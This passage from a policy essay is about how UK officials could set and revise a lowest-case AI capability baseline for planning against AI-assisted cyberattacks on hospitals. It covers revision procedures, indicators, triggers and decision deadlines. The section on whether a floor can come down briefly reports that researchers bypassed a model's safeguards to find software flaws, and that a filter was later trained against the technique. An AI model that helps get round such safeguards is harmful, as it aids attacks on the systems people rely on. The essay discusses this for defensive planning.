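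The two figures were not comparable, because the influenza scenario left out any government response, while the scenario for a new disease assumed that contact tracing would control the outbreak. The Inquiry found that the risk assessments did not always explain such assumptions. Planners likewise need to tell readers that the AI plateau baseline leaves out new government measures.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies team from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the team did not realistically have the capacity to plan for several pandemics. Her objection is serious, because writing a plan for each scenario would take a lot of work and the Inquiry could not show that more scenarios would have saved lives. But the official planning for AI doesn't need a separate plan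 for every future. Testing one plan against a floor and a high case takes much less work, as the Corps's teams show.

### When caution makes the floor too low

Experts who want to avoid exaggeration may produce estimates lower than the evidence warrants. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that climate scientists do this because their profession values restraint and scepticism. In one of their cases, the UN's climate panel projected in 2007 that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because the published science offered no agreed way to estimate them. The panel stated the omission, but people quoting the range can easily leave that caveat out.

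Later work suggests that the bias is not general. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 older projections of global temperature and found that 14 were consistent with what happened, after allowing for differences between expected and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Törnqvist and Dangendorf (2025) found that the panel's mid-1990s projection for sea level was also close, at about 8 centimetres over 30 years compared with an actual 9. But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, so the shortfall was again in the part that scientists found hardest to measure.

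Attacks that hospitals never detect might be the hardest part of an AI floor to measure. If the official leaves them out, readers may assume there are none. Cautious assumptions can also compound. If a planner lowers the number of users, the uses per user and the effect of each use by a fifth each to be safe, the estimated impact falls by almost half. It is better to make the best estimate of each factor under the plateau and apply a single, stated reduction at the end.

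### A model wording

If the official wants to include a probability, it should be the chance that hospitals will suffer at least 100 attacks. That should be much higher than the 38.6% chance that economists gave the slow-progress scenario, because most faster scenarios would also bring at least 100 attacks. A reader who saw "39%" beside "100 attacks" could easily conclude that there will probably be fewer.

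With invented figures, the statement at the front of the hospital plan might read:

> Hospitals should prepare for between 100 and 400 successful AI-assisted attacks in 2030. The lower figure is the smallest we considered credible in December 2026, not our forecast, and we think there is a 90% chance that the true number will be higher. Both figures assume no new government measures and exclude attacks that hospitals fail to detect. The money approved so far pays for faster updates and preparations to rebuild hospital networks, but not for the rebuild itself, which hospitals would need to cope with 400 attacks.

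## Revising the baseline as AI changes

The statement at the front of the hospital plan gives a date, December 2026, because a plateau baseline expires. If AI keeps improving until March 2027, the earliest plateau still possible starts from the AI of March 2027, and December's floor is too low:

capability floor at a review = best ability measured so far that people will still be able to use

Each advance in AI raises the lowest level at which progress could plateau, so even officials who are sure a plateau is coming have to keep revising the baseline until progress stops.

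### How long the first UK floor lasted

The UK has already had to replace one set of scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) described AI as of October 2023 but came out in April 2025. The current set replaced it in June 2026, with an annex that matches each new scenario to its closest predecessor. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints.

| | AI Disappoints (2023 set) | Slow Burn (2026 set) |
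|---|---|---|
| Lowest capability setting for 2030 | Gradual improvement; "call and response" systems with human oversight; no self-improvement | Automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones; supports discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs or learn continuously after release |
| Capability score | 1 | 1 |
| Access score | 1 | 3 (the annex gives 2) |
| Adoption score | 2 | 1 |

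The first baseline, the AI Disappoints scenario, lasted about two years at most. It allowed for some semi-autonomous agents by 2030, but only in organisations that had overcome practical barriers, and AI still struggled with multi-step tasks. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that chatbots had developed into agents that carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention. The agent products it cites date from 2025, 15 to 26 months after the October 2023 evidence behind the scenarios. The scenarios came out 18 months after that evidence, so the baseline was out of date either on publication or within eight months of it.

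The office had warned that some of its scenarios might soon be out of date, because AI was developing quickly and unpredictably. Part of the baseline is still accurate, since AI systems still make factual errors. But the AI Disappoints scenario included an "AI bust" in 2025, with investors pulling out. Instead, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

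The scores don't show most of this change. Capability is 1 in both sets, although the descriptions are of very different technology. The adoption score fell from 2 to 1, even though the new text describes wider use, because the office redefined the scale around what was plausible in 2026. A department that had copied only the scores into its plan would conclude that the baseline had stayed the same or dropped, so it should copy the descriptions and their dates too.

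When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and tested its policies only against the three faster futures. That assumption will probably not need revising as soon as a plateau baseline would. But the tests can't show which measures would be worth their cost if AI stalled, so the department would need a separate plateau baseline to find its minimum response.

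### A revision procedure

The hospital official could revise the baseline in five steps:

1. Write beside each figure the date of the measurement, not the date of the publication that reported it.
2. Name the observations that would raise the floor. One might be an open-weight model that breaks into a test copy of a hospital network that earlier models couldn't enter.
3. Set the next review for a date before capability is likely to have changed materially.
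4. After each change, estimate the impact again for every outcome. Simply scaling up the old figures would be wrong, because better AI can reduce some harms.
5. Test every measure again, including those that failed last time.

The last step can change the plan considerably. In the earlier invented example, the full rebuild failed the plateau test because it cost £45 million more than faster updates alone and prevented only £10 million more damage. Under continued progress, it prevented £55 million more damage than faster updates alone. If AI improves for two more years and the official's new plateau estimate matches the old figures for continued progress, the rebuild would be worth its cost even if AI never improved again. The official would then add it to the minimum response in December 2028.

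To set the review interval, the official might count a doubling of task length as a material change. A doubling took about seven months on the long-run trend and would take about three and a half at the pace METR recently estimated for Anthropic. The Government Office for Science's figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling roughly every three months, though two measurements are weaker evidence than a fitted trend. A review every three months would be reasonable. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

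Specialists' forecasts can become outdated within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reviewed a forecast from 14 January that the length of tasks AI models can complete would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15. The best measured model at the time managed about five hours. By 5 March, a newer model was estimated to manage about 12, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was still below the forecast's low figure of 15 hours, but almost ten months of the year remained.

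Frequent revision is disruptive. Hospitals sign contracts for several years, and Sarma and colleagues warn that starting and stopping research investment as timelines shift is expensive. The official can limit the disruption by updating the figures every quarter but changing the spending only when a measure starts to pass the test or clearly stops passing it. A quarterly update could be a page long. Rewriting a full set of scenarios takes much more work and can happen less often.

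### Whether a floor can come down

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as happened in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic employees.

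Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July.

For nearly three weeks, the best publicly available AI was worse than before. A planner who had taken Fable 5 as the floor on 10 June would have been wrong two days later. But the AI capabilities available to attackers probably hardly changed. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic then tested whether less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and they did. Fable 5 had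 also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model tested could do that too.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified. But the tests show that a planner should check whether people can still do the same thing with another model before lowering a baseline.

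Defenders lost more, because Anthropic's partners were using Mythos 5 to protect software and the company had to withdraw it on the evening the order arrived. The government approved its return to a group of US organisations on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. A British hospital whose security depends on such a model should have a second option. The risk of losing access may last, since the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for releasing frontier models is voluntary "in name only".

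Better safeguards can also reduce harm. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The filter makes Fable 5 harder to misuse but doesn't affect other models that can do the same work. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such bypasses. The official should lower the floor because of a safeguard only if attackers have no equally useful model without it.

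The impact floor can fall even when the capability floor doesn't. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some organisations, including in health care, from using AI. If hospitals stopped using AI to book appointments after a run of mistakes, the minimum effect on clerical jobs would fall even though the software hadn't got worse.

Finally, planners may have to lower the floor because the original measurement was too high. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. If planners raise the floor after every high reading and never lower it, they will gradually build measurement errors into it. It is safer to set the floor near the bottom of the interval and correct it in either direction when better data arrive. A loss of access, however, may be brief, so the official could wait until it has lasted for two reviews before lowering the floor.

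### Indicators and triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest five kinds of indicator for following AI progress:

| Indicator | What to watch | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Tests on which memorised answers don't help | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on more novel ones |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does | Large gains in programming; people still direct the research |
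| Economic value | Workers' productivity, use beyond pilot projects, national statistics | Gains for some workers, but none visible in national figures |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring improvement | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading model |
| Sensitive abilities | Government tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

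Only the last directly raises the floor for attacks on hospitals. The others help the official judge how soon it might rise. For example, if AI took over much more AI research, attackers' tools would not improve immediately, but the official should hold the next review sooner.

The table also shows how quickly such entries go out of date. By June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The reasoning entry lists AI as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but Sarma and colleagues report elsewhere that one model had scored about 85% on it by 20 February.

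They recommend turning some indicators into triggers, observable events that planners name in advance as reasons to reassess a plan. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind long timelines.

But Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, mastered tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years and gained users very quickly, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because people can't easily specify the right threshold in advance, disagree about its importance when AI reaches it, and need to fit the response to circumstances they didn't foresee.

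The two positions are compatible if a trigger starts a review without dictating the response. The risk is that the review changes nothing, as happened with the earlier milestones. The hospital plan could reduce that risk by specifying who must decide, by what date, and what happens if nobody does. For example, money for the rebuild could become available 60 days after the trigger unless a minister objects. The June withdrawal is a reason to keep the minister's power to object, because a government acted on one report within days of a model's release and reversed itself in less than three weeks.

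The trigger's wording also needs care. In June the Government Office for Science cited evidence from April that AI could already do *some* coding tasks that take people weeks. Whether that meets the first of Sarma and colleagues' examples depends on how many projects AI has to complete, how reliably, and with how much help. If the official doesn't settle these points beforehand, people who dislike the consequences can argue that the trigger hasn't been met.

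Measurements can also arrive late or not at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may take some time to test a new model or may skip it. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

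The pace of AI progress seems easier to measure than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% whichever assumptions it used. The task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a seven-month doubling time, an error that large would make a trigger set at a fixed task length go off about eight months too early or too late. The official should therefore use more than one indicator and not base an expensive decision on a single threshold.

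### When the decision has to come before the trigger

A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act. The gap is easy to calculate:

time by which the decision must precede the trigger = lead time − warning time

Suppose the staged plan has paid for the designs, training and contracts, which take two of the rebuild's five years, leaving three years of building. Suppose also that attackers can routinely get past updated software from January 2031, and that the trigger comes one year earlier, in January 2030. The new networks will be ready in time only if building starts by January 2028, two years before the trigger. If the official waits for the trigger, they will be ready in January 2033, after two years of exposure. Late test results and the wait for the next quarterly review could easily add another six months.

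An earlier trigger would give more warning, but it might have to be very early. Suppose updates stop protecting hospitals once AI can complete month-long tasks, or about 167 working hours, half the time. Task length is only a rough stand-in for hacking ability. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years, so a trigger that gives three years' warning must be set at just under five hours. The best model had already reached about five hours when Cotra made the January forecast, so the official would have had to start building around the beginning of 2026.

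If task length doubled every three and a half months instead, the trigger would have to be set at about eight minutes. A signal that early is weak evidence of whether month-long tasks will ever be possible. It would go off in futures where AI later stalled, and the health service would then pay for a rebuild it didn't need.

A plan that starts at the floor and adds measures only as the floor rises has no warning time, because the floor rises only when someone has demonstrated the new ability. Each added measure therefore arrives a full lead time late. The delay matters little for software updates, but for the rebuild it means three years of exposure even if the preparations are complete. Waiting saves money if AI plateaus, so it can be a reasonable gamble when the measure is expensive and the possible damage is bearable.

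The official can make the gamble explicit by writing a decision deadline beside each postponed measure. For the rebuild in this example, the deadline is January 2028. Ministers would then have to either start building, beginning with the most exposed hospitals, or accept the risk, even if no trigger had been met.
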